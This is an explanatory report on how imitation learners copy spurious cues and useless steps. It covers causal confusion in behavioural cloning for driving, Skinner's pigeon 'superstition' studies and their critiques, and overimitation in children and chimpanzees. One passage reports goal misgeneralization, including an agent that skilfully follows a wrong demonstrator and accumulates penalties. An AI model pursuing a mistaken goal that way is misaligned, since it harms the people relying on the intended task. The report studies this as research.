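# When imitation from a few demonstrations copies superstitions instead of the causes of success

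## What does it mean for an imitator to copy a superstition?

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by showing it how an expert does it. Engineers use it for driving, robotics and games, because demonstrating a task is often easier than writing a formula that scores how well a machine performs it. But a recording of an expert includes what the expert did and everything in view at the time, without indicating which details mattered. A learner can rely on the wrong details and still reproduce the recording almost perfectly.

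*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which two neural networks of the same design learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. One network receives an image of the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. The other receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first has learned to brake only when the brake light is on, although the light is an effect of braking. The paper backs the thought experiment with experiments on simple control tasks and video games.

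Each recorded run of the expert is a *demonstration*: a sequence of observations and actions, here camera images and pedal movements. A *policy* is the rule by which an agent chooses an action from what it observes. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy by supervised learning, which means adjusting a network until its outputs match known answers, and here the known answers are the expert's actions. For n demonstrations of H steps each, Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write the usual objective as

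$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi_h(a_h^i \mid x_h^i)}$$

where x and a are the observation and the expert's action at step h of demonstration i, π(a | x) is the probability that the policy gives to that action, and Π is the set of policies the network can represent. Minimising this sum is the same as maximising the log-likelihood of the expert's actions. The formula has no term for why the expert acted, and none for whether the car arrived.

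Suppose a log of 1,000 frames contains ten stops for pedestrians, and the expert holds the brake for 20 frames each time. In each frame, the light shows whether the brake was down in the previous frame. The rule "brake when the light is on" then disagrees with the expert only on the first frame of each stop and the first frame after it. That makes 20 frames in 1,000, so the rule matches the expert 98% of the time. The rule "brake when a pedestrian is in the way" would match every frame if the network could spot every pedestrian, but if its pedestrian detection is wrong in 5% of frames, the light is the better predictor. In *few-shot imitation*, the learner gets only a handful of demonstrations, either as training data or in a model's prompt. These may contain a single stop, in which case only two frames distinguish the rules.

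When a policy that follows the light rule drives the car, it starts with the light off, so it does not brake. The light then stays off, and the car goes through every crossing. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes the opposite failure, in which a car brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking, because in the demonstrations braking was nearly always followed by more braking. Both are cases of *distribution shift*, the difference between the situations in the demonstrations and those the learner meets when it acts. In both cases the policy causes the shift, because its own actions produce its next observations.

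This is why it matters how one scores a policy. *Open-loop evaluation* scores its predictions on recorded expert data, and *closed-loop evaluation* lets it act and scores the outcome. A survey of driving systems, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), puts the difference in terms of whose situations count: the ones the expert reached, or the ones the policy gets itself into. The light rule scores 98% in open loop and hits the first pedestrian in closed loop. (In a simulator, one hopes. Safety confines closed-loop driving tests to simulation, as *Comfortably Stuck* (2026), a critique of one such benchmark, points out.)

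The light and the braking occur together in the recordings because they share an earlier cause. A pedestrian steps out, the expert presses the brake, and a moment later the light is on and the expert is still braking. A *confounder* is a variable that influences two others and so makes them correlate, although neither causes the other. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous observation and action together as the confounder, while *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) names the road hazard itself.

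The light is a *spurious cue*, meaning that it correlates with the expert's action in the demonstrations without causing it. An *intervention* would show this, because if somebody switched the light on by hand on an empty road, the expert would drive on. In the notation of causal inference, cloning estimates p(A | X), how often the expert takes action A when X is present, but a policy that has to handle new situations needs p(A | do(X)), how often the expert would take A if somebody set X from outside. When a cloned policy fails because it relies on spurious cues, the failure is called *causal confusion*.

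Spencer and colleagues dispute the causal diagnosis. They argue that the learner in the 2019 paper's set-ups can observe the supposed confounder, so cloning would find the right policy given unlimited data covering every situation and a network able to represent the expert. They blame limited data and limited networks, but grant that a hidden confounder would do harm even with unlimited data. For few-shot imitation, their argument mostly changes what the fault is called, since a handful of demonstrations falls far short of unlimited data.

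### An action, a cue or a goal

From here on, *superstition* means relying on an action, cue or goal that accompanied success but did not cause it. The brake light is a wrong cue. Mistakes about actions and goals look different in practice.

The usual example of copying a wrong action is a story about a pot roast. USC Digital Folklore Archives' *Why We Cut the Ends off the Pot Roast* records a family that cut the ends off every roast before cooking it, until somebody asked the grandmother why. She had done it because her pot was too small, and it did nothing for the meat. The story may not be true, since Snopes collects variants of it, including one about a family that cuts two inches off every new broom because somebody had a short broom closet.

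A learner driver can pick up the wrong cue from an instructor. The instructor pulls away when the traffic light turns green, the car in the next lane does the same, and the pupil learns to go when that car goes. This fails when the next lane has a green arrow but the pupil's light is still red. A robot in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) made much the same mistake. It had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book lay on top. In its demonstrations, a white background was associated with the horizontal pull. Tested against that background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, causing that book to fall, and it succeeded in only 44% of attempts. Rebalancing the demonstrations raised the success rate to 84%.

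An imitator can infer the wrong goal even when every action and every cue looks right. Suppose a house guest sees the host open the kitchen window each evening and concludes that the host likes a cool room, when the host is actually letting out the smell of frying. Both explanations give a reason to open the window every evening until the host serves a salad in January, when there is no smell to let out. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar case in a language model. The prompt held ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to ask for. Given 6 + 2, the model asked "What's 6?" before it answered 8, although the prompt also told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. The ten examples fit "ask for whatever is missing, then answer" and "ask something, then answer"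 equally well.

An agent with a mistaken goal can do more damage than a clumsy one, because it still has the skill to pursue that goal. In another of their cases, an agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the experimenters replaced the expert with a bot that took a wrong order, the agent followed it capably and piled up penalties, scoring worse than an agent that did nothing, which would have scored about zero.

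These mistakes are not sharply separated. Cutting the roast was useful to the grandmother because her pot was small, and a cook who had learned that cue would cut only when using a small pot. The family did not see her constraint. Infants can sometimes use information about such constraints. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Kiraly in which 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. The infants used their foreheads too if her hands were free, but used their hands if she was holding a cloth around herself, apparently because the cloth explained why she had used her forehead.

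A policy that copies an expert's useless action has predicted the expert correctly. If the expert taps the dashboard before every trip, a perfect clone does too, and asking what the expert would do can't reveal that the tap is pointless. To find that out, someone has to skip the tap and see whether the car still starts.

### From Skinner's pigeons to cloned policies

The word comes from animal psychology. Skinner's 1948 paper *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* reported that when hungry pigeons were fed at regular intervals regardless of what they did, most developed their own rituals. He called this "a sort of superstition" and compared the pigeons to card players with a ritual for changing their luck, and to a bowler who keeps twisting an arm after releasing the ball. In his account, an act that happens to come just before food becomes more frequent because of the timing alone.

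Cloned policies can also rely on a coincidence as if it were a cause. But the pigeon is fed after it acts, whereas a cloned policy receives no reward during training and learns only from what another agent did. Foster and colleagues describe the learner's task as approaching the expert's performance on a reward the learner never observes. The pigeon is therefore wrong about the effects of its own action, while the clone is typically wrong about the causes of someone else's. The pigeon also has a chance to correct its error, because it gets fed even when it happens to stand still, which is some evidence against the ritual. A fixed set of recordings in which the expert always performs the ritual contains no such evidence.

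*The New Associationism* (2026), a philosophical paper on deep learning, matches psychology's categories of learning to those of machine learning. Operant conditioning, where consequences shape actions, is closest to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial from a reward signal. In classical conditioning, an animal learns to predict, as Pavlov's dog learned that the bell meant food. By that mapping, a policy that brakes at the dashboard light is more like the dog than Skinner's pigeon, because it learns to predict the expert's next action, although it then takes that action itself.

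The machines that resemble the pigeon are agents trained on reward. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained five agents on a small video game in which a player can hand points to a banker and get more back after a delay. All five learned to pay the banker, run to the far edge of the board and wait in a corner, some at the top and some at the bottom. The corner had nothing to do with the payout, but the walk there took about as long as the delay, so the agents tended to get paid as they arrived. The walk may have helped them time the delay, which would make the behavior less purely superstitious, but an agent waiting next to the banker could have reinvested sooner.

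A learner can also acquire a superstition from reward and pass it on to an imitator. A card player picks up a ritual because lucky hands happened to follow it, and an apprentice who clones the player's behavior copies the ritual without having had any lucky hands.

Not all psychologists use "superstition" as Skinner did. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism* treats superstitions primarily as beliefs, which need not show in behaviour. In this report, a policy can copy a superstition without believing anything. We can test whether it relies on a cue or step by changing that cue or step and observing what the policy does.

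### Why matching the demonstrations proves little

Shah and colleagues describe the general problem. Two settings of a network's parameters can both do well on the training data but behave differently in later situations. Which one training produces depends on the network's built-in biases and on chance factors such as its random starting values. Holding back some demonstrations for testing helps little, because the brake light comes on in those too. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes causally confused agents as having low open-loop loss but poor closed-loop performance.

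Foster and colleagues restate a standard guarantee that if a policy disagrees with the expert on a fraction ε of the expert's steps, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, then over H steps its total reward falls short of the expert's by at most about H²ε. For the light rule's 2% and a run of 1,000 steps, that bound is 20,000. The shortfall can never exceed 1,000 in such a run, so the guarantee adds no information.

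They also prove a more encouraging result for an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation. The chance that expert and policy disagree *anywhere* in a run is the same whichever of them is driving, and that chance limits how far the policy can fall short of the expert. The light rule agrees with the expert on 98% of frames but disagrees in every run that contains a stop, so the 98% is misleading largely because it averages over frames. The result assumes that the world stays as it was, so it does not cover a car with a broken bulb. Counting whole runs also works poorly for a network that outputs steering angles, which will hardly ever match a human exactly and so will disagree in nearly every run.

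The gap is large in current driving models. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LaWanle*, tested four leading models on ordinary turns. When the models planned from moments in a human's recorded drive, 86–95% of their plans succeeded. When they had to drive through turns in three photorealistic simulators, they passed only 9–68%, depending on the model and simulator, even though the passing rule was more lenient. The recorded human drive passed 88–100%. These results are good evidence against trusting open-loop scores, but they aren't evidence of superstition. Small heading errors inside the junction caused many of the failures, and rotating each plan by the car's heading error rescued about half of the failed turns tested.

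Open-loop scores can still be useful. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared published results across benchmarks. The distance between a planned path and the expert's path hardly predicted closed-loop driving. Over seven methods the rank correlation was −0.36, where −1 would be perfect, and it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A newer score that checks each plan for collisions, leaving the road and lack of progress reached 0.90 over eight methods. Eight is a small sample, but the difference makes sense because the newer score measures whether a plan would work rather than how closely it resembles the expert's. Rank correlation only compares the order of methods, though, so a high correlation doesn't show that the top-ranked method drives well.

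## How do animals and people acquire superstitions from accidental rewards?

Before an imitator can copy a useless ritual from an expert, someone has to come up with it. Skinner's pigeons had no one to copy. Skinner kept each bird at 75% of its well-fed weight and put it in a cage for a few minutes a day. Every 15 seconds, a clock swung a food hopper within reach for five seconds. This is a *response-independent schedule*, in which rewards arrive by the clock or at random, regardless of what the subject does.

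Six of the eight birds developed rituals so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly when counting them. One bird turned anticlockwise around the cage two or three times between meals. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies from side to side. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

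### Skinner's feedback loop

In Skinner's explanation, the food hopper appears while the bird happens to be doing something, such as tossing its head. Food makes a hungry animal more likely to repeat whatever it has just done, so the bird tosses its head more often. The next delivery is then more likely to come during a toss, which strengthens the habit again.

Suppose the bird initially spends a tenth of its time tossing its head. About four of the first 40 deliveries will coincide with a toss. If those four raise tossing to half of the bird's time, about 20 of the next 40 deliveries will coincide with one. The clock has not changed, so the extra evidence for the ritual comes from the bird tossing its head more often.

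Each unrewarded repetition weakens the habit, so a superstition forms only if food happens to follow the act often enough. Skinner found that feeding pigeons every 15 seconds was very effective and every minute much less so. He explained that shortly after a meal, a pigeon is usually still near the hopper and doing much the same things each time, so a quick second delivery will probably reward the same act as the first. A longer wait, he added, also allows more unrewarded repetitions. Once a bird had its ritual, though, Skinner could stretch the interval to a minute or even two. One bird fed every minute started with a sharp turn of the head to the left, which grew over many hours into a hop from the right foot to the left.

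Skinner then switched the clock off for this bird. Stopping the reward and waiting for the behaviour to fade is called *extinction*. The pigeon hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping almost stopped. When the clock started again, the hopping came back. After a second extinction, the hop never reappeared. When the food returned this time, the bird developed a different ritual of walking about the cage, as one would expect if the ritual depends on chance.

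The 10,000 hops, the most famous number in the paper, are weak evidence of superstition. If hopping really had released the food, the bird would also have kept hopping for a while after the food stopped. Extinction shows how persistent a habit is, and both useful and useless habits can persist. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to keep the feeder running and change what the bird does. In Skinner's experiment the food would still come, because a clock controlled the feeder regardless of the bird's behavior.

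Skinner's account of how the rituals arose has less support. Steele (2019), in *Superstition Experiment (Staddon and Simmelhag 1971)*, lists details missing from the 1948 paper, including the number of sessions, the method for identifying each ritual and how close in time each one came to the food. The last omission is the most serious because his account depends on that closeness.

### Why the birds' rituals look alike

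Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) collected the missing measurements in *The "Superstition" Experiment*. An observer watched pigeons throughout the time between meals and pressed a button to record each of 16 kinds of behaviour. Four of the birds received free food on two schedules, one every 12 seconds and the other at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds.

Each bird settled into a two-part sequence. Soon after a meal it might turn in circles, flap its wings or point its beak at the ceiling. These *interim activities* varied from bird to bird. Later in the interval the bird switched to a *terminal response*, which continued until the food came. With one temporary exception, the terminal response was pecking at the wall around the hopper. The interim activities rarely coincided with food, so accidental reward can't easily explain them. Staddon and Simmelhag suspected that some of Skinner's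 rituals were interim activities, because these are often more noticeable than terminal responses.

Their most damaging result for Skinner's account was that a frequently rewarded habit disappeared. In the early sessions, three of the four birds spent most of their time with their heads in the hopper opening, and this was also what they were most often doing when food arrived. By Skinner's account, the habit should have grown stronger, but pecking abruptly replaced it. In Bird 49, the change came between the seventh and eighth sessions, although the bird had not pecked in any earlier session. According to Steele, the bird had until then spent more than 90% of the last two seconds before food with its head in the hopper. With 64 meals per session, that makes roughly 400 pairings of the act with food before the change.

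Staddon and Simmelhag preferred an explanation closer to Pavlov's conditioning than to Skinner's loop of accidental reward. Pigeons peck at food, so once the passage of time signals food, it also elicits pecking. They acknowledged that this *stimulus substitution* did not explain every case, since other laboratories had seen lasting rituals without pecking.

Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, fed birds at Skinner's 15-second interval in a larger chamber. After eating, the first four birds tended to circle away from the hopper, then return and step from side to side along its wall, bumping it with their breasts while bobbing and swinging their heads. One bird often stood nearly still beside the hopper instead. None pecked the wall. The routine was already visible in the first two sessions, and it included most of the movements that Skinner had described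 as separate rituals. An observer who records only each bird's most striking movement can therefore mistake one shared routine for several individual ones.

If a hungry pigeon were equally likely to be doing any of five things when its first meal arrived, the chance that four pigeons would all be doing the same thing would be 1 in 125. Real pigeons vary less than that, and a defender of Skinner could say that the loop strengthens whatever most pigeons do near a hopper. Timberlake and Lucas therefore also tried to steer the loop toward particular behaviors.

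Over three days they rewarded two birds for pecking the wall and two for turning in circles, then switched all four to food that came regardless of what they did. If accidental rewards build habits, an act that already fills much of the interval between feedings should be rewarded most often and persist. Instead, both acts declined rapidly and the wall routine took over. They also repeated Skinner's extinction test with four birds, withholding food for 12 sessions until the birds stood almost motionless. When food returned, so did the old routine, whereas Skinner's bird had eventually picked up a new one. In another experiment, staying near the hopper for three seconds produced food, but the birds did not do it consistently more. If deliberately rewarding a behaviour barely changes it, rare accidental rewards seem unlikely to have made it a habit.

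The form of the ritual depended more on the species and the layout of the room. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor, two of four pigeons circled it with their heads down, as pigeons do when searching the ground for scattered grain. In *Superstition revisited*, Fernandez and Timberlake (2020) fed several kinds of bird on timed schedules and again found foraging behaviour typical of each species, with no rituals unique to individual birds. Ring-necked doves behaved much like pigeons, while chickens scratched and pecked at the floor, according to a review by Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*. So these rituals are largely behaviours the animal already had, which frequent feeding brings out.

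Skinner's explanation may still hold early in training, with accidental rewards shaping a pigeon's first few sessions before the common routine takes over. Ono (1990), in *Superstitious behavior in humans and nonhumans*, doubts that the later experiments replicate Skinner's, because they emphasise birds' settled behaviour. Timberlake and Lucas think Skinner probably watched his birds early in training, when behaviour may vary more, and their impression was that their own birds' behaviour started out more variable and then converged. Their birds also differed in how much they scratched or swung their necks, and those trained to turn went on moving around more than those trained to peck.

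### Can coincidence keep an old habit alive?

Accidental rewards might maintain a ritual that began for a good reason, even if they can't create one. Neuringer tested something like this in 1970 with pigeons that had never been in an experiment. He gave each bird food for its first three pecks at a key, then delivered food regardless of what it did. The birds kept pecking. In FORRT's replication atlas, *Superstitious Key Pecking After Three Peck‐Produced Reinforcements* records one repeat of the experiment, by Gleeson and colleagues in 1989, as successful. In Neuringer's version, each peck also set off a flash of light, which might itself have become rewarding. Gleeson and colleagues left out the flash, and the pecking still persisted.

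Three meals are about as small as a training set gets. The birds did earn those meals by pecking, so they learned a rule that was true at first and later stopped being true, like the family that kept trimming its roasts after the small pot had gone. When Gleeson and colleagues checked the timing, they found that the free food rarely if ever arrived at the exact moment of a peck, so the habit was sustained by something looser than the immediate pairing that Skinner described.

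Ingvarsson and Fernandez are sceptical of such experiments for two further reasons. In many other experiments, pigeons that had learned to peck for food pecked much less when it became free, often hardly at all. Many of the experiments also used lit keys, and a pigeon will start pecking a lit key if the light merely comes on before food, and will keep pecking even when each peck prevents food from coming. Continued pecking may therefore be another feeding behaviour that the light and food trigger. A better test would use an arbitrary act, such as turning in a circle, which is one of the acts that died out in Timberlake and Lucas's birds.

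Their review also questions whether closeness in time is the right thing to look at. For a reward to maintain an act, it has to be more likely after the act than at other times. One can write the difference as

$$\Delta = p(\text{food} \mid \text{act}) - p(\text{food} \mid \text{no act})$$

Δ is zero on a response-independent schedule, no matter how often food follows the act. In experiments, making a reward equally likely with and without the act can suppress the act, even though the reward often comes right after it. But a learner has to estimate both probabilities, and a bird that hops through nearly the whole interval gets little chance to learn how likely food is when it doesn't hop.

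Behaviour therapists deliberately do something close to Skinner's experiment. To reduce problems such as self-injury, they give a client attention, food or breaks on a timer. If accidental pairings were powerful, this treatment should often strengthen the problem behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez cite a meta-analysis that found a large reduction instead (standardised effect −1.58), and they know of no applied study in which clients developed superstitious rituals. Accidental strengthening was rare, and it reversed quickly when therapists withheld a scheduled reward if the problem behaviour had occurred in the last few seconds. Therapists usually record only a few behaviours, so they could miss an odd new habit, but the predicted harm has mostly failed to appear across a lot of real-world practice.

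### Buttons, levers and a mechanical clown

People pick up many superstitions by watching others, but the experiments here concern habits that people develop from their own rewards. Wagner and Morris (1980), in *Acquisition of Superstitious Behavior with Children*, put twelve preschoolers with a mechanical clown that delivered marbles every 15 or 30 seconds, which the children could trade for toys. Five children acquired what the researchers counted as superstitions, such as touching the clown or making faces. Four others favoured certain behaviours that the researchers could not clearly call superstitious, and three did very little. The pigeon dispute is a reason for caution here too, since small children may well make faces at a mechanical clown without being rewarded.

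Adults seem to be less susceptible. In an experiment Ono published in 1987, 20 students sat in front of three levers and received rewards every 30 or 60 seconds, or at varying times, regardless of what they did. Only three developed consistent superstitious behaviour. Ingvarsson and Fernandez also describe two experiments by Rey and colleagues, each with nine students. In the first, free rewards temporarily raised the rate of a useless response in three of the nine, but the effect did not recur when the researchers repeated the condition with the same students.

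Superstition was easier to produce when one of the available actions really did bring rewards. In *Experimental control of superstitious responding in humans*, Catania and Cutts (1963) gave people two buttons. Pressing one produced rewards at varying intervals that averaged 30 seconds, and pressing the other never did. Most people pressed both. When someone pressed the useless button and then the working one, a reward sometimes followed so soon after both presses that the whole sequence would seem to have produced it.

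Catania and Cutts then added a *changeover delay*, so that after a press on the useless button, the working button could not produce a reward until some time had passed. These subjects then pressed the useless button less or stopped pressing it. This fits the idea that the superstition had persisted because rewards came soon after useless presses, but the subjects may also have changed their behavior because each useless press now postponed the next reward. Other people developed complicated superstitions even with the delay in force from the beginning.

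Language makes superstition more complicated in people than in pigeons, because people make up rules and then follow them. Ingvarsson and Fernandez describe experiments by Aeschleman and colleagues in which some participants had to try to stop the word "bad" from appearing on a screen, although they had no influence over it. Those who saw the word very rarely, or never, were more confident that they had found a way to control it than those who saw it often. If the word never appeared, anything they did to prevent it would have seemed to work. The experiments measured what participants reported, so they show a mistaken belief but don't show that reward had strengthened any particular action.

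### Can the subject tell that it did nothing?

Skinner's account seems to require an animal that can't distinguish what it caused from what happened on its own. Killeen tested this in pigeons in 1978. A bird pecked at a lit key, which sometimes went dark because of a peck and sometimes by itself. Two side keys then lit up, and the bird earned food by choosing one if its peck had caused the change and the other if it hadn't. The birds were right 80–90% of the time. They tended to attribute the change to their own peck when it came soon after one, or when that answer earned a larger reward. Killeen concluded that superstition comes from such biases and not from an inability to detect causes.

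Gomes-Ng, Cowie and Elliffe (2023), in *Is superstitious responding a matter of detectability?*, repeated the experiment with six pigeons and varied the event they had to judge. Sometimes the key light went off, sometimes food arrived for three seconds, and sometimes the chamber went dark for three seconds. They scored accuracy with

$$\log d = \tfrac{1}{2}\log\left(\frac{C_{\text{caused}}}{E_{\text{caused}}}\times\frac{C_{\text{free}}}{E_{\text{free}}}\right)$$

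where C and E count correct and wrong choices on trials where the bird did or did not cause the event. The formula removes any overall preference for one key. A bird that always leans towards "I did it" might be right three times for every error on the first kind of trial and wrong three times for every correct choice on the second. The two ratios cancel and the score is zero, which is chance.

The pigeons were fairly good at judging whether they had caused the light, and less good with the darkness. With food they were close to chance, and extra training did not bring them up to the level they reached with the light. This is a problem for Killeen's conclusion, because Skinner's birds were getting food. Gomes-Ng and colleagues still agree with Killeen, because a superstitious bird should be biased towards reporting that it caused the event. Their birds showed no such general bias and mostly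 just preferred the right-hand key.

Their argument is only partly convincing. A bird that guesses is not treating its own behavior as the cause, but it also lacks the information it would need to stop. But the poor scores may reflect forgetting more than causal confusion. A pigeon has to turn away from the keys to eat, and three seconds later it must choose between them. Blackouts of the same length reduced accuracy less, so something about food itself seems to interfere, either with memory or with the posture the bird uses to keep its answer ready.

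People can judge their own influence well under some conditions. Gomes-Ng and colleagues cite an experiment in which students tapped a telegraph key and rated how much the tapping caused them to gain or lose points. Their ratings roughly matched the true probabilities. But people may also have a bias that the pigeons lacked, a tendency to credit good outcomes to their own actions. Researchers discussing their own experiment in Live Science's *'It's better to be safe than sorry'* report this tendency. They suggest that the habit can be useful, because a pointless ritual may do less harm than missing a real connection.

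### What remains of accidental reinforcement

Skinner's explanation is still repeated, though much of its evidence has not held up. *Superstitious conditioning shapes the illusory experience of free will under causal determinism*, a theoretical paper from May 2026, presents it as settled. A letter in the *Letter/Observer Forum* of APS Observer, a psychologists' magazine, had objected to the same account after an October 2008 article, arguing that closeness in time is not enough for learning and that the birds' behaviour is not idiosyncratic. The letter is largely right about the pigeons. Accidental reward can still matter, though, since people stopped pressing the useless button once a delay separated pressing it from the payoff.

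All sides in this dispute agree that hungry pigeons fed on a timer perform elaborate acts that have no effect on the food. This report counts those acts as superstitions whichever theory is right. The later experiments challenge the idea that a coincidence can teach a pigeon any act. Many acts fit the bird's experience equally well, and which one it learns depends mostly on what pigeons already tend to do near food, much as a network's built-in biases help determine what it learns in Shah and colleagues' account.

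The cause matters for getting rid of the ritual. A ritual sustained by coincidences should fade when the coincidences stop, even if food keeps coming. Timberlake and Lucas tested this with four new birds by cancelling the next meal whenever a bird came near the hopper wall between meals, except in the first few seconds after eating. All four developed the wall routine anyway. Three later did less of it, mostly switching to other familiar routines such as circling or standing off to one side. The fourth kept stepping and bobbing along the wall, although it lost meals by doing so.

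## When do people copy an expert's useless steps?

A child who acquires a superstition from rewards that don't depend on behavior can pass it on to a child who watches. In a 1989 experiment, researchers told three preschoolers that their rewards depended on what they did. In fact the rewards came at irregular times, about every 15 seconds on average, and the sessions included stretches with no rewards. Two of the three kept making a useless response for more than 20 sessions. The researchers filmed one child responding and showed the film to five other preschoolers before their first session. Two of them then kept responding for more than 15 sessions. Ten children who got neither the film nor the false instruction generally did not respond.

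Five children are too few to say how often such a habit spreads. But the ten controls got the same free rewards, so the rewards alone rarely started the habit. The children who copied stopped responding during periods without rewards, so the film alone was not enough to sustain it.

Nothing those children did affected the rewards. An expert's routine usually mixes useful and useless steps, which makes the copier's job harder.

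### A useless step in a clear box

Psychologists call the copying of unnecessary steps *overimitation*. *Causal knowledge and imitation/emulation switching in chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and children* (Horner and Whiten, 2005) compared 12 young chimpanzees at a Ugandan sanctuary with 16 nursery children in Scotland, aged three and four. A human demonstrator removed a bolt from the top of a box and pushed a rod into the hole beneath, where it hit a barrier. The demonstrator then opened a door at the front and used the rod to pull out a reward. Only the steps at the door were needed to get the reward. The study used an opaque box and a clear one, through which anyone watching could see the rod hit the barrier.

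Each subject tried both boxes, and half started with the clear one. The table gives the median share of rod insertions that went into the useless hole.

| | Opaque box | Clear box |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees, opaque box first | 59% | 6% |
| Chimpanzees, clear box first | 8% | 0% |
| Children, opaque box first | 71% | 80% |
| Children, clear box first | 80% | 75% |

The chimpanzees copied the useless steps when the box was opaque and mostly dropped them when it was clear. But those that started with the clear box still ignored the top when they moved to the opaque one. The children copied the useless steps whether or not they could see inside. The experimenter left them alone in the room for their attempts, because children in a pilot study had told her they thought the game was about copying her.

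The demonstrator repeated the routine three times before each participant's first attempt. Horner and Whiten think the repetition may have made the useless part look deliberate. They contrast this with an earlier experiment in which the demonstrator said "Oops" after a useless action and three-year-olds left that action out.

Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016), in *Social Learning in the Real-World*, put the clear box among the games at Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, an experimenter posing as another visitor went through the useless and useful steps once, pulled out a note, laughed at it, put it back and walked off. Of the 100 people who saw this, 84 performed all or part of the useless sequence, compared with 18 of the 121 who tried the box without seeing anyone use it. Adults copied about as much as children. Of the 84 who copied, 78 removed the bolt the way they had seen, by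 pushing or by dragging it.

The two groups were not strictly comparable. Visitors who reached the box before the experimenter could start went into the comparison group, and the researchers counted only people who got the note out. Neither problem looks big enough to explain the gap between 84% and 15%.

Laboratory results with adults are less consistent. *Investigating the Mechanisms of Cultural Acquisition* reports that adults copied useless steps even under time pressure with money at stake, but that fewer than half did so when they thought the demonstrator was a fellow participant. Yet most people copied the woman at the zoo, even though she also looked like an ordinary person.

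### Do copiers think the step works?

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007), in *The hidden structure of overimitation*, argue that young children copy useless steps because they mistake them for causes. On their account, a child who watches an adult handle an unfamiliar object automatically treats every deliberate action as part of how the object works. They call this *automatic causal encoding*. *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, a cross-cultural study, calls it the "causal confusion account", which is easy to confuse with the machine-learning term, though the child's error is closer to the pigeon's than to a cloned policy's.

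Lyons and colleagues tested their account by trying to stop children from copying useless steps. In training, an experimenter opened familiar containers with useless steps added, such as tapping a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praised three- to five-year-olds for pointing out the silly steps. The children then watched him open a new, largely transparent puzzle object, again with a useless step. They performed that step far more often than children who had the same training but worked out how to open the object themselves. The children who had been best at spotting silly steps copied as much as the rest. In another group, an explicit warning that he might do something "silly and extra" made no detectable difference.

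In one test, the experimenter told the children that the study was over and gave them a prize. He pretended to be in a rush and asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the toys back in the puzzle objects. On two of the three objects, the children copied the useless step about as much as before. On the third they copied it less, but still four times as often as children who had never seen it done.

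The best evidence that children copy a useless step because they believe it helps cause the result comes from a test with an object in two halves. The useless step was on one half and the useful step was on the other. Children copied the useless step when a connector joined the halves, but when there was a gap between them, copying fell to about the level of children who had seen no demonstration. Children who copy only to join in a game would have no reason to copy less because of the gap. However, the test involved 29 children, and the difference between the two versions was only moderately clear (p = 0.04).

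In *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies, Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues conclude that mistaken beliefs about causes can't be the whole explanation. Children of similar age in a later experiment by McGuigan and Robertson dropped the useless steps once they heard that the study was over. Hoehl and colleagues also describe an experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which children watched two adults open a container, one with useless steps and one without. One adult then left, and the other gave the children the container. The children added the useless steps only if the adult who had performed them stayed. Both groups had seen the same evidence about the container, so the difference must have come from which adult stayed.

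That fits a social motive, either wanting to be like the demonstrator or believing that this is how one ought to do it. In several experiments that Whiten and colleagues cite, preschoolers protested when a puppet skipped a useless step. The social explanation is also compatible with part of the result with the two halves. According to Hoehl and colleagues, children do copy actions with no physical connection to the reward in some studies, typically ones where the experimenter stays to watch.

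In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014) showed 94 children aged five to eight how to do simple tasks, with useless actions included. In one task, the demonstrator tapped the lid of a box twice before opening it to get a toy duck. The researchers told the children to be as quick as they could, but 62% still copied at least one useless action. Children who saw a live demonstration copied an average of 2.9 of the five useless actions, compared with 1.2 for those who saw a video. Afterwards the children rated actions on a scale from sensible, represented by a smartly dressed man, to silly, represented by a clown.

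The children rated the useless actions they had copied as sillier than the ones they had left out. If copiers thought the tap helped to open the box, they should have rated the copied actions as less silly, especially since children who skipped the tap had just seen the box open without it. The difference was slight (p = 0.05), and the analysis counted each trial separately although each child contributed up to five. It is therefore safer to conclude only that copiers didn't find the useless actions more sensible, not that silliness encourages copying. These children were older than those in the 2007 experiments, and Marsh and colleagues suggest that causal beliefs may matter more before the age of five and social motives later.

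Whiten and colleagues favour a "copy-all, refine later" account, in which people copy the whole routine because it is a good guide to what will work, then drop steps as experience shows that they are unnecessary. This explanation requires neither a firm belief that the steps are necessary nor a wish to fit in. It suits the zoo study, where the demonstrator had gone and nobody seemed to be watching. It also fits some findings in the review by Hoehl and colleagues. Children were less likely to copy useless steps if they had already explored the container for themselves or seen the short method.

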